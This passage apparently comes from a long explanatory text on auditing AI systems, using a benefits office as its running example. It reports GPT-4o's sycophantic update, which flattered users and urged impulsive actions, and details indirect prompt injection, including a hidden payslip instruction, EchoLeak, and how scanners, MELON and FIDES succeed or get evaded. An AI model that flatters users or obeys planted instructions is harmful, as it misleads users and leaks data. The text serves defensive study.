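An audit covers a fixed sample, whereas the monitors that Gupta and colleagues built keep checking while the system is in use. They test individual fairness, the requirement that similar people get similar treatment. Somebody first has to define a distance between applicants, a distance between outcomes, and a limit for each. A sequence of decisions is fair in this sense if, for every two applicants x and x′ with outcomes z and z′,

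distance(x, x′) ≤ ε implies distance(z, z′) ≤ δ

where ε is the largest difference at which two applicants still count as similar, and δ is the largest difference in outcome that the requirement allows between them.

When a new decision arrives, the monitor searches the stored cases for applicants within ε of the new one whose outcomes differ from the new outcome by more than δ. Gupta and colleagues call these cases the witness set. If there are any, the monitor raises an alarm and passes them to a person, who can look for a legitimate reason for the difference. The monitor needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on models too large to verify mathematically.

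In experiments on standard fairness datasets, the monitors found violations in most of the models, including some trained specifically to be fair, although that training generally reduced the number of violations. Even for models with more than 350 million parameters, each check took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds. An alarm proves that the model breaches the requirement as defined, but a model that has triggered no alarm may still breach it, because an offending pair may not have arrived yet.

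Most of the moral judgement lies in defining which cases are similar. Two households of two with monthly incomes of 2,149 and 2,151 are nearly identical, but Rule 12 approves one and refuses the other because the limit is 2,150. A monitor that compares incomes would therefore flag two correct decisions. The office could set the monitor to treat incomes on either side of the limit as different, but it would then also have to decide which differences in age, address, gaps in employment and everything else in the file justify different treatment.

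Monitors for group fairness compare rates between groups instead. They can discard individual decisions and keep only running totals, so they use less memory and store less personal data. But an investigator can't use them to find the particular pair of applicants whom the office treated differently.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

With unequal treatment, a reviewer can at least compare two decisions. Harm from flattery is harder to identify, because encouraging one person once is often the right thing to do.

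On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the company's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

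The update generally did well in automated evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour. People also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results. Some expert testers who tried it by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI hadn't explicitly flagged in the hands-on testing. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no evaluation in the release process measured it.

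OpenAI gave favourable numbers more weight than a few people's unease. By Sunday 27 April, early usage and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI initially attributed the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but combined badly. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B tests also relied partly on these ratings. Because users' immediate approval helped both to train the model and to evaluate it, the tests were a poor check for sycophancy. In a passage of its first post that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI concedes that it "focused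 too much on short-term feedback".

This failure was silent but measurable. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. The account is the company's own and gives no figures for the tests, so outsiders can't judge how strong the testers' warning was.

### Later evidence on flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in the first version of a paper on sycophantic advice, point out that flattery is hard to assess in a single reply because personal questions have no agreed correct answer. They therefore looked across thousands of cases, measuring how often models endorse users' actions and comparing this with how people respond.

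The published version of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They selected only posts where the community had voted that the poster was in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the poster is zero by construction. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The verdict is only a community vote, though, and Cheng and colleagues note that their human responses probably reflect American norms.

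Experiments can provide evidence that no collection of replies can, because they measure people after the conversation. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After eight rounds, those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and were more willing to ask it for advice again.

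In related experiments with imagined conflicts, the effect was about the same whether the reply was warm or neutral in tone, and whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. Labeling the advice as AI-written would therefore probably not protect people much. All these results concern people's intentions right after one exchange, so they don't establish what months of such advice do to a friendship.

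### Dependence in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for longer-term patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week of December 2025. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill counts only if it has one of these effects, and not every act of deference counts.

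A transcript rarely reveals what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a second graded the rest from "none" to "severe". Confirming a user's delusion, for example, has severe potential to distort reality. The potential to distort actions is severe when a user hands over many decisions in different areas of life. On a validation set, more than 95% of the grades fell within one level of a human's.

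The most common severe risk was the potential to distort reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. For an assistant that held 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 daily. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with fewer than 1% of those on software.

Evidence of actual harm was rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, a user regretted something they had done, such as sending a partner a message the model had written. Some said of such messages that "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because most people who had adopted false beliefs still held them, and those who regretted something later had little reason to return to the chat and say so.

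Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up ratings than average. An organisation that relies on satisfaction scores could therefore mistake this kind of harm for success, as OpenAI did.

Because of privacy limits, Sharma and colleagues could analyze only one conversation at a time. A whole conversation reveals far more than a single reply, but dependence can also build up across many separate chats, which this method can't link. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, and Claude models graded the Claude conversations.

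People also disagree about the standard. Sharma and colleagues hold that people should discover their own values, so an assistant that supplies moral verdicts puts that at risk even if the verdicts are wise. They acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. Someone who thinks adults may hand over decisions if they like would count fewer of these conversations as harmful. OpenAI faced a version of this problem and concluded that a single default personality can't suit every preference.

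### When reasonable people disagree

Lukk's aid requests contain a clear case of such disagreement. Besides the names, he varied why people needed help. Some had been laid off, some had quit, and some had been fired because of their drinking. These reasons affected the models' decisions roughly ten times as much as race or gender did. The models favoured people whose need had an outside cause, much as people in Western countries do in surveys.

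Someone who thinks help should depend on need alone will say that the models wronged the person who drank, while someone who thinks it should depend partly on responsibility may find the models' behavior reasonable. Lukk measures how closely models follow the human pattern, but doesn't treat that pattern as a target for fairness.

Evaluators usually grade such outputs by asking several people to rate them and taking the average or majority rating, which discards any disagreement. On a five-point scale, a letter that everyone rates 3 has the same average as a letter that half the panel rates 1 and the other half rates 5.

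A panel that preserves disagreement can reveal objections that a majority vote hides. Suppose a benefits office asks 20 people, 6 of whom have claimed benefits, whether a letter is demeaning. Five of the 6 claimants say yes, but only 2 of the other 14 do, so the letter passes by 13 votes to 7. If the office records each rater's experience along with their vote, it learns that most of the raters who know what it is like to receive such a letter object to it. The office would need a larger panel before relying on this figure, because with only 6 claimants the 95% interval for the share who would object runs from about 36% to nearly 100%.

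It would also need to find out why raters disagree. If they change their answers when they see the same letter a week later, the cause may be carelessness or an unclear question. If their answers are stable and they give reasons, the disagreement is more likely to be about values.

Sometimes the test question is flawed. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, experts agreed with 92% of the prepared labels for lending and 88% for hiring, but only 67% for medical triage. The clinician reviewing the triage cases rejected three "no" labels because triage ranks patients by priority and doesn't turn them away. Averaging that objection with other scores would have hidden the flaw.

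Keeping the disagreement gives the office better information, but the office still has to decide. A rule that blocks any letter most claimants object to gives claimants a veto, and a majority vote lets the largest group on the panel decide.

### Complaints and appeals as data

People affected by an output may notice wrongs that no designer thought to test for. An office can use what they notice by storing every complaint and appeal with the output and its trace, recording the kind of wrong alleged, and comparing the numbers across groups and months. A successful appeal also provides a case with a known correct outcome. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital compliance officer who orders a model retrained on the basis of patients' reports.

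A feedback form needs an option for reporting unfair treatment. Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, a guide for product designers, recommends letting users flag biased outputs. Yet its sample feedback form offers only factual errors, incomplete output, missing or questionable sources, unsafe or problematic content, and "Other". Someone who suspected unfair treatment would have to choose one of the last two, where the report would be hard to find later.

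Complaint counts are a poor estimate of how often people are wronged. An applicant who has to send a second payslip doesn't know that others didn't have to. Someone may be grateful to a chatbot that flattered them into a bad decision. People also differ in how readily they appeal. If one group challenges 20% of wrongful refusals and another challenges 2%, the first group will file ten times as many appeals for the same number of wrongful refusals. The office can correct for this by also reviewing a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

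### Why no detector settles which standard applies

Better measurement can't make up for the lack of a standard, because reasonable standards can conflict. Alexandra Chouldechova proved one such conflict in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), a paper prompted by a dispute over software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that the software wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones. The vendor replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups.

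Suppose the benefits office uses a tool that flags claims for a fraud investigation. For each group of claimants, define four quantities:

- p, the base rate, is the share of claims that are fraudulent.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of fraudulent claims that the tool misses.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of honest claims that it flags.

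They obey the identity

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting the flags in a group with N claims. The tool correctly flags p × N × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of honest claims flagged. Dividing that by the total number of honest claims, (1 − p) × N, gives the FPR.

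Now let the tool be equally reliable for two groups, with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both, and let the base rates be 50% and 30%. (Real fraud rates are far lower; these keep the arithmetic simple.)

| Per 1,000 claims | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 500 | 300 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Honest claims | 500 | 700 |
| Honest claims flagged | 150 | 90 |
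| False-positive rate | 30% | 13% |

In both groups, 70% of flagged claims are fraudulent, and the tool misses the same share of fraud. Yet an honest person in group A is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as an honest person in group B.

The office could remove this gap only by creating another. To bring group A's rate down to 13% while keeping the PPV at 0.7, the tool would have to catch only 30% of the fraud in group A instead of 70%. If it kept catching 70%, the PPV in group A would have to rise to about 0.84, and a flag would be stronger evidence against someone in group A than against someone in group B. As long as the base rates differ, all three measures can be equal across the groups only in extreme cases, such as a tool that never flags an honest claim.

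The conflict can arise without prejudice, since a tool that ignores group membership and passes every paired test could still produce this table. But the base rates may be misleading. If investigators have searched group A more thoroughly in the past, the records will contain a larger share of its fraud, and part of the difference in base rates will come from the searching.

The law gives incomplete guidance on which standard to use, because laws differ between places, often name no measure, and may permit things that still wrong people, such as the letter about the applicant's drinking. Some people still think the law should choose the standard, since courts and legislatures have authority that a software team lacks. Gao and colleagues report that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face class-action claims that its hiring software discriminated against Black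 applicants, women and older workers. New York City requires bias audits that compare how often an automated hiring tool selects people from each group. By that kind of measure, the fraud tool would look unequal because it flags 50% of group A's claims and 30% of group B's, even though its flags are equally reliable for both groups.

Others would let the public deliberate. A panel of citizens, including people who claim benefits, could hear the evidence and decide which errors matter most. This gives the people affected a say and opens the choice to challenge. But the result could still be unjust, because a majority might well endorse the pattern Lukk found and give less help to people with addictions, who would be few on any representative panel.

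A third reply is that the context usually points to the right measure. Investigations burden honest people, which is a reason to equalise false-positive rates across groups. An office that hands out help should compare how often it refuses qualified people in each group, because that is its worst error. A doctor mainly needs a risk score to mean the same thing for every patient.

This narrows the choice, but people can describe the same context differently. Gao and colleagues hold that a hiring tool fails if it favours either race, so they count the tilt towards Black names as a fault. Someone who believes hiring should make up for past discrimination could accept the same 3.01-point tilt as a remedy.

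## Injected instructions: following text that has no authority

In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. The material might be an uploaded document, a web page, an email or the result of a database search. For example, a benefits office's AI assistant should treat an applicant's payslip as evidence and not follow any instructions in it. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that manage computer networks, tests whether a system will take an action when the only authorisation for it appears in untrusted text.

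Indirect injections, jailbreaks and honest misreadings have different causes. In a jailbreak, a user who wants harmful help writes a prompt designed to get it from a model that would normally refuse. Someone who splits a harmful project across several sessions also wants the harm. In an indirect injection, the user has usually asked for something legitimate, and a third party has tampered with the material. An honest misreading needs no attacker. The assistant might read 2,310 as 2,130 because the scan is blurred. Costa, Köpf and colleagues note in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that models make mistakes even when all their data is trustworthy, and that the consequences can be similar to those of an attack.

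Injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the documents as one sequence of text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, explains that the model only predicts what comes next and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. In one example, a job applicant hides a line of text in a CV to make a recruiter's system approve the CV for interview.

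### Why the letter looks right

Suppose the rules let the benefits assistant use whichever recent payslip best reflects an applicant's normal pay. The applicant earned 2,090 in February and 2,310 in March, and the income limit for the household is 2,150. The March file contains white text on a white background with an instruction to use the February payslip. The assistant drafts this:

> We have approved your application for the housing supplement. Your monthly income is 2,090, which is below the limit of 2,150 for a household of two (Rule 12). We based this decision on your application form and your February payslip.

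The figures match the documents, the rule is correct, and the letter is polite. An assistant that chose February on its merits, perhaps because the March pay included overtime, would have written the same letter. The letter doesn't show where the instruction came from, which is where the fault lies.

The trace includes the text of the March file, so a careful reader would find the hidden line there. But the assistant might have chosen February even without that line. To find out whether the line made a difference, the office has to run the request again without it, several times if the answers vary, and compare the results. This comparison tests for noninterference, which means that changing untrusted input must not change what the system does beyond what is allowed. The earnings on a payslip, for example, are also untrusted input, but they are supposed to affect the decision.

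The office also needs a record of where each piece of text came from. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a log omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the system broke the rule, no matter how many events the log contains.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a flaw of this kind, known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office software. Microsoft's entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes a "command injection" that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The entry rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. According to the codes behind that score, the attack was not complex and required neither an account nor any action by the victim.

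Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) adds that the instructions arrived in an email and that Copilot didn't properly isolate untrusted material from the private data it could access. Checking Copilot's replies for accuracy or offensive language would have missed that a stranger's email could cause private data to leave the organisation.

Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time it published the entry, and customers didn't have to do anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously. EchoLeak shows that a widely used product was open to this attack, but not that anyone lost data.

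### Scanning the incoming text

Researchers often compare defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It tests agents, which are systems in which a language model calls other programs, or tools, to carry out a task. Its 97 user tasks simulate office work, travel booking, banking and use of the chat service Slack. The benchmark plants an attacker's task in the data the agent reads, then uses programs to check which of the two tasks the agent completed.

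*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined these tasks into 629 attack cases and tried four styles of attack on each defence. The table shows the results for GPT-4o. Attack success is the share of cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's whole task. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the figures are more useful for comparing defences than for estimating today's risk.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success, average | Attack success, strongest style |
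|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 69.1% | 16.1% | 51.0% |
| Small text classifier | 38.1% | 21.3% | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o as text scanner | 81.4% | 20.8% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Tool filter | 66.0% | 65.5% | 2.3% | 6.5% |
| MELON | 68.0% | 58.8% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

A text scanner checks each document for text resembling a planted instruction before the agent acts on it. This adds one model call per document, which takes little compute with a small classifier and more with a large model.

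The small classifier flagged 61.9% of harmless runs, which made it close to unusable. GPT-4o flagged none of them, but it missed at least a fifth of the injected texts. Zhu and colleagues inferred this from the runs in which the agent finished the user's task under attack, because the scanner would have stopped those runs if it had flagged the injection. Most of these misses did no damage because the agent ignored the instruction. But the scanner also stopped many runs in which the agent would have ignored the instruction, which is why the agent completed so few tasks under attack.

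A scanner's main weakness is that the same words can be harmless in one place and an attack in another. An applicant may legitimately write "please use my February payslip" in a cover note, and the assistant should treat this as a request to consider. Attackers can also rephrase, and David C warns against blocking known phrases because there are endless ways to word the same instruction. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, found that safety classifiers designed for chat did poorly on instructions planted in an agent's working environment.

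### Checking whether an action serves the task

Another approach is to examine what the agent is about to do, rather than the wording of the documents. The tool filter in the table is a simple version. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and selects the tools the task needs. The system blocks the others, so an agent that only has to summarise a document can't send money.

The filter often removes tools that the task needs. With o3-mini, a small reasoning model, it cut the share of tasks completed from 57.7% to 4.1% when there was no attack. It also does nothing against an attack that uses the same tools as the task. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill needs the payment tool, and an attacker can try to change the account number.

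A finer check compares each embedded instruction with the user's request. He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trained two models to do this. They generated the training examples with a simulated attacker rewarded for variety, so that the models wouldn't learn to recognise only a few patterns. Six kinds of adaptive attack then succeeded 2.92% of the time on average against one model and 3.75% against the other, and none exceeded 10%. The attackers could adjust their attempts to the model's responses but couldn't inspect the model itself.

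This defence requires retraining the model, which an office that rents its model from a supplier may be unable to do. The office could instead have a second model review every tool call, which adds a model call each time. Fixed rules are much faster. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record of it.

The hidden line in the March payslip would probably pass a relevance check. The assistant has to choose a payslip, so an instruction about which one to use is relevant to the task, and following it requires no unusual tool.

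### Probes on the model's internal state

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. If the model starts to represent a new task after reading a document, a probe trained on examples of this may detect the change before the model acts. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds little computation. But it requires access to the model's internals, which suppliers of commercial models rarely give their customers.

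Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results for prompt injection probes, which inspect tool call results before the model acts on them and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. In a coding test with a strong automated attacker, the probes reduced the share of successful attempts from 56.87% to 12.80%. For Claude Sonnet 5 without extended reasoning, they reduced it only from 40.30% to 37.51%.

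Anthropic doesn't say in these results which signals the probes read or how often they flag harmless text. The figures therefore show what this safeguard adds in one company's products, but are weaker evidence about activation probes in general. A probe that detects a change of task could also miss the payslip instruction, because the assistant is still doing the task the office gave it.

### Running the request again with the task masked

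Zhu and colleagues' own defence, MELON, is a form of paired test in which the changed feature is the user's request. At each step of a run, MELON does the following:

1. It keeps the documents and tool results the agent has received so far, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as summarising the content and carrying out any instructions in it.
2. It asks the model what to do next, and stores any tool calls the model proposes.
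3. It compares the next tool call in the real run with every stored call, using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning.
4. If the similarity exceeds 0.8, it stops the run.

An agent that is following its user needs the user's request to decide what to do. Without the request, it has no reason to send a payment to a particular account. If it proposes the same payment anyway, the instruction must have come from the documents. In symbols, a successful attack makes

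P(next action | request, history, documents) ≈ P(next action | documents)

MELON has to store earlier calls because the two runs can make the same call at different steps. The real run may finish the user's task before turning to the attacker's, while the masked run goes straight to the attacker's. MELON also compares only the tool calls, since the accompanying text can differ even when the calls match. When Zhu and colleagues compared whole responses instead, the strongest attack succeeded 17.33% of the time, up from 0.95%.

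The masked run roughly doubles the cost of model calls. MELON also raised false alarms on 9 of the 97 harmless tasks (9.28%). In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues fairly argue that these are real security risks. But people ask agents for this kind of help, and where attacks are rare, most of the alarms would come from such requests.

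Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that got past MELON on three models. In 48 of them, the attacker's goal was to change what the agent told the user, for example to talk the user into an expensive purchase. MELON can't detect this because it only compares tool calls. It would also miss the payslip instruction if the assistant's only output were a letter.

When a task involves answering questions from a document, a defence can also discard the material needed for the answer. *MINE* (2026) tested several defences on such questions with an attacker who had planted two passages in each document. MELON kept attack success low only by discarding needed material, and accuracy fell to 9.80%, or 0.86% with longer documents.

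The full title of the MELON paper calls the defence "provable", but the proof covers an extended version that averages n masked runs, each with a different neutral request. If the average similarity score is μ and the alarm threshold is θ, the chance of an error is at most exp(−2n(θ − μ)²). With 100 runs and a gap of 0.2 between μ and θ, the bound is about 0.03%. The bound holds only if the runs err independently, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same documents every time. It also requires attacks to score above the threshold on average, which an attacker who knows about the defence will try to prevent.

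### Designs that track where text came from

Information-flow control records where each piece of data came from and restricts what that data can influence, so it doesn't depend on guessing whether a piece of text or an action is malicious, as all these detectors do. In a simple version that David C quotes from an online discussion, a model's privileges drop to a person's level when it processes information from that person. An assistant that has read an applicant's file could do only what the applicant is allowed to do.

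CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, was one of the first major designs of this type. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a proposal for adapting it for companies, explains that CaMeL writes its plan of tool calls in a restricted version of Python. Before each call, it checks where the call's data came from. The design doesn't need access to the model's internals. But even restricted Python has features that make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

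Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a similar system called FIDES, which gives every value two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything that combines trusted and untrusted values is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the value. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that combines them.

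Suppose an officer at the benefits office asks the assistant to summarise the three newest documents in a file and send the summary to a manager. FIDES would handle the request like this:

1. The officer's request is trusted. The planner, a language model that can call tools, reads it and calls the tool that fetches the documents.
2. The documents come from the applicant, so FIDES labels them untrusted. It stores their text in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.
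3. The planner passes the variable to a second language model, which has no tools, and asks it for a summary. FIDES stores the summary in another variable, also untrusted.
4. The planner proposes a message to the manager with the second variable as its content.
5. Before the message goes out, a program checks the labels against the policy. The choice of tool and the choice of recipient must both come from trusted data, and the recipient must be on the list of permitted readers. Both conditions hold, so the program sends the message.

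If one of the documents contains a hidden instruction to send the file to an outside address, only the second model reads it, and that model can't send anything. If the planner had read the documents itself, everything it proposed afterwards would carry the untrusted label, and the program would block the message. The check doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so rewording the instruction doesn't help the attacker.

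The hidden instruction can still spoil the summary, for instance by making the second model return an empty one. The policy could also require trusted message content, but then the assistant could never send a summary of an untrusted document.

Some tasks require the planner to learn something from untrusted text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no. Costa and colleagues reason that one bit is unlikely to hijack the planner, so a policy may let the planner act on it. In the payslip case, though, one bit is enough for the attacker, because the claim depends on whether the answer is February or March, and the attacker can still choose between them when the answer is limited to those two months.

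FIDES also doesn't enforce full noninterference, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive for practical use. It blocks private data from going directly to someone who shouldn't have it, but an observer might still infer something about the data from which tools the agent calls and in what order.

### Safety and completed tasks under FIDES

Without policy checks, 152 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an ordinary GPT-4o agent and 21 succeeded against FIDES. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either system, because the program blocks forbidden calls from both.

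Costa and colleagues reached that zero after reviewing AgentDojo's verdicts by hand. Its scoring program had counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on. Across the systems they tested, the attacks they stopped counting as successes included calls that the policy had blocked, actions that the policy permits and attacks that only altered text. So the zero means that no attack violated the policy, but an attacker could still have changed what a user read. The researchers also labelled a data field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. An organisation has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from, and an attack could get past the checks through a field wrongly labelled trusted.

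The price of this safety is unfinished work. The table shows how many tasks GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| System | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

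FIDES recovers some of the tasks that the checks would otherwise block, but it completes far fewer than an unprotected agent. Some of the losses are intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy exists to prevent. Other losses happen because the model mixes up variable names or makes unnecessary calls, and these should become rarer as models improve. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks doubled to 16 points.

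Researchers have since extended the approach to other parts of an agent. *Flowsh* (2026), for example, applies information-flow control to the shell, the command line through which an agent runs programs.

### Attack success rates in late 2026

Defences that look strong against a fixed set of attacks have often failed once attackers adapted. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks for each combination of agent and defence. On GPT-4o-mini, these attacks succeeded more often against four of five defences that had kept the success rate of the fixed attacks near zero. Designs that restrict the whole system tended to hold up better. Any report of a success rate therefore needs to describe the attacker.

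OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that 0.21% of indirect attacks by the company's automated attacker succeeded against Astra, compared with 3.77% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) had earlier reported that direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. OpenAI also used its automated attacker to train Astra, so the model may do worse against attackers that use different methods.

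A low success rate can still matter when an attack takes almost no effort to repeat. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.21%, about two of those emails would work.

Tests by outside organisations allow comparisons between companies. The security firm Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them. The paper's contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so it isn't fully independent of the developers. Gray Swan built a benchmark from 1,804 competition attacks that worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 1.0% of cases against Claude Fable 5.1 and in 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. For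 most other models the figure was between 24% and 53%.

These rates also depend on the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September figure for the same model is 4.8%. Between the two figures, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports and began testing with its standard misuse classifiers switched on.

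Anthropic also reports tests of Fable 5.1 in coding, computer use and browsing. The coding and computer-use attackers optimised their attacks on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. The browser attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, with 10 attempts per scenario. The extra safeguards were the probes and, in the browser test, a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

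| Setting | Successful attempts without extra safeguards | Successful attempts with extra safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

In the coding test, all the successful attacks without extra safeguards were on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The system passes a request to that model when one of Anthropic's classifiers suspects that the request could assist a cyberattack, as happened with about 64% of the requests in the test. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests, and none of the attacks on those succeeded. A safeguard against cyberattacks had thus made users more vulnerable to injected instructions, and a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed this.

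Anthropic considers this attacker much stronger than those its users are likely to face, because a real attacker doesn't know the target's exact setup and risks detection with every attempt. With the probes on, fewer than 13% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker eventually succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios. The second figure matters more to an organisation that expects persistent attackers.

*INFUSE*, from October, reports 41,824 attack runs on 19 models. A substantial fraction of the attacks changed what the agent did. More capable models were not reliably more resistant, and models rarely refused the planted instructions explicitly. Strengthening the agent's standing instructions was the most effective single defence, although its effect on ordinary tasks varied between models.

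### Whether anyone can remove the problem

David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable and contrasts it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for ordinary data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure the database never treats the field's contents as a command. After a decade of break-ins, safer defaults made the attack rare. Language models have no equivalent boundary between instructions and data. Training a model to prefer its user's instructions, or marking documents as data, makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't create that boundary.

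In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

This view concerns guarantees rather than rates, so the fall from 3.77% to 0.21% between two OpenAI models doesn't refute it. The lower rate does affect how much the remaining risk matters. An office might accept a 0.21% chance of a spoiled summary, but not the same chance of sending its files to a stranger.

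The usual response to the NCSC's warning is to limit what the model can do, which David C also recommends. An attacker who controls the model can do no more than they could with direct access to its tools, and ordinary software can enforce limits on those tools whatever the model does. David C also advises logging tool calls and investigating failed ones, because attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

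The benefits office, for example, could let the assistant open only the current applicant's file and block it from sending messages or making payments. A hidden instruction could then no longer make the assistant leak other people's records, but it could still influence the draft decision on the applicant's claim. To prevent that, the office could have a program, rather than the model, choose the payslip by a fixed rule, such as always using the latest one. If the choice requires judgement, the assistant could attach a note to the draft explaining that it chose the payslip after reading text supplied by the applicant, so the officer would know which part of the file to check.

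## Harm divided among individually harmless outputs

Some harms leave no evidence in any single file, unlike an injected instruction, which leaves a line of text that an officer can find. For example, a person might send a benefits office's AI assistant thirty questions over a month and turn the answers into a guide to making false claims. The assistant is right to answer each question, because honest applicants also ask which documents prove a tenancy or how the office treats cash wages.

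In the strict form of this failure, a fair reviewer would pass every output, and only the combination is harmful. Stricter checks on single outputs wouldn't help, since they would mostly refuse honest users. The missing evidence is in other runs, as it is with unequal treatment. In many real cases, though, the pieces are slightly suspicious even on their own, and some detectors depend on that.

### Division on purpose and by accident

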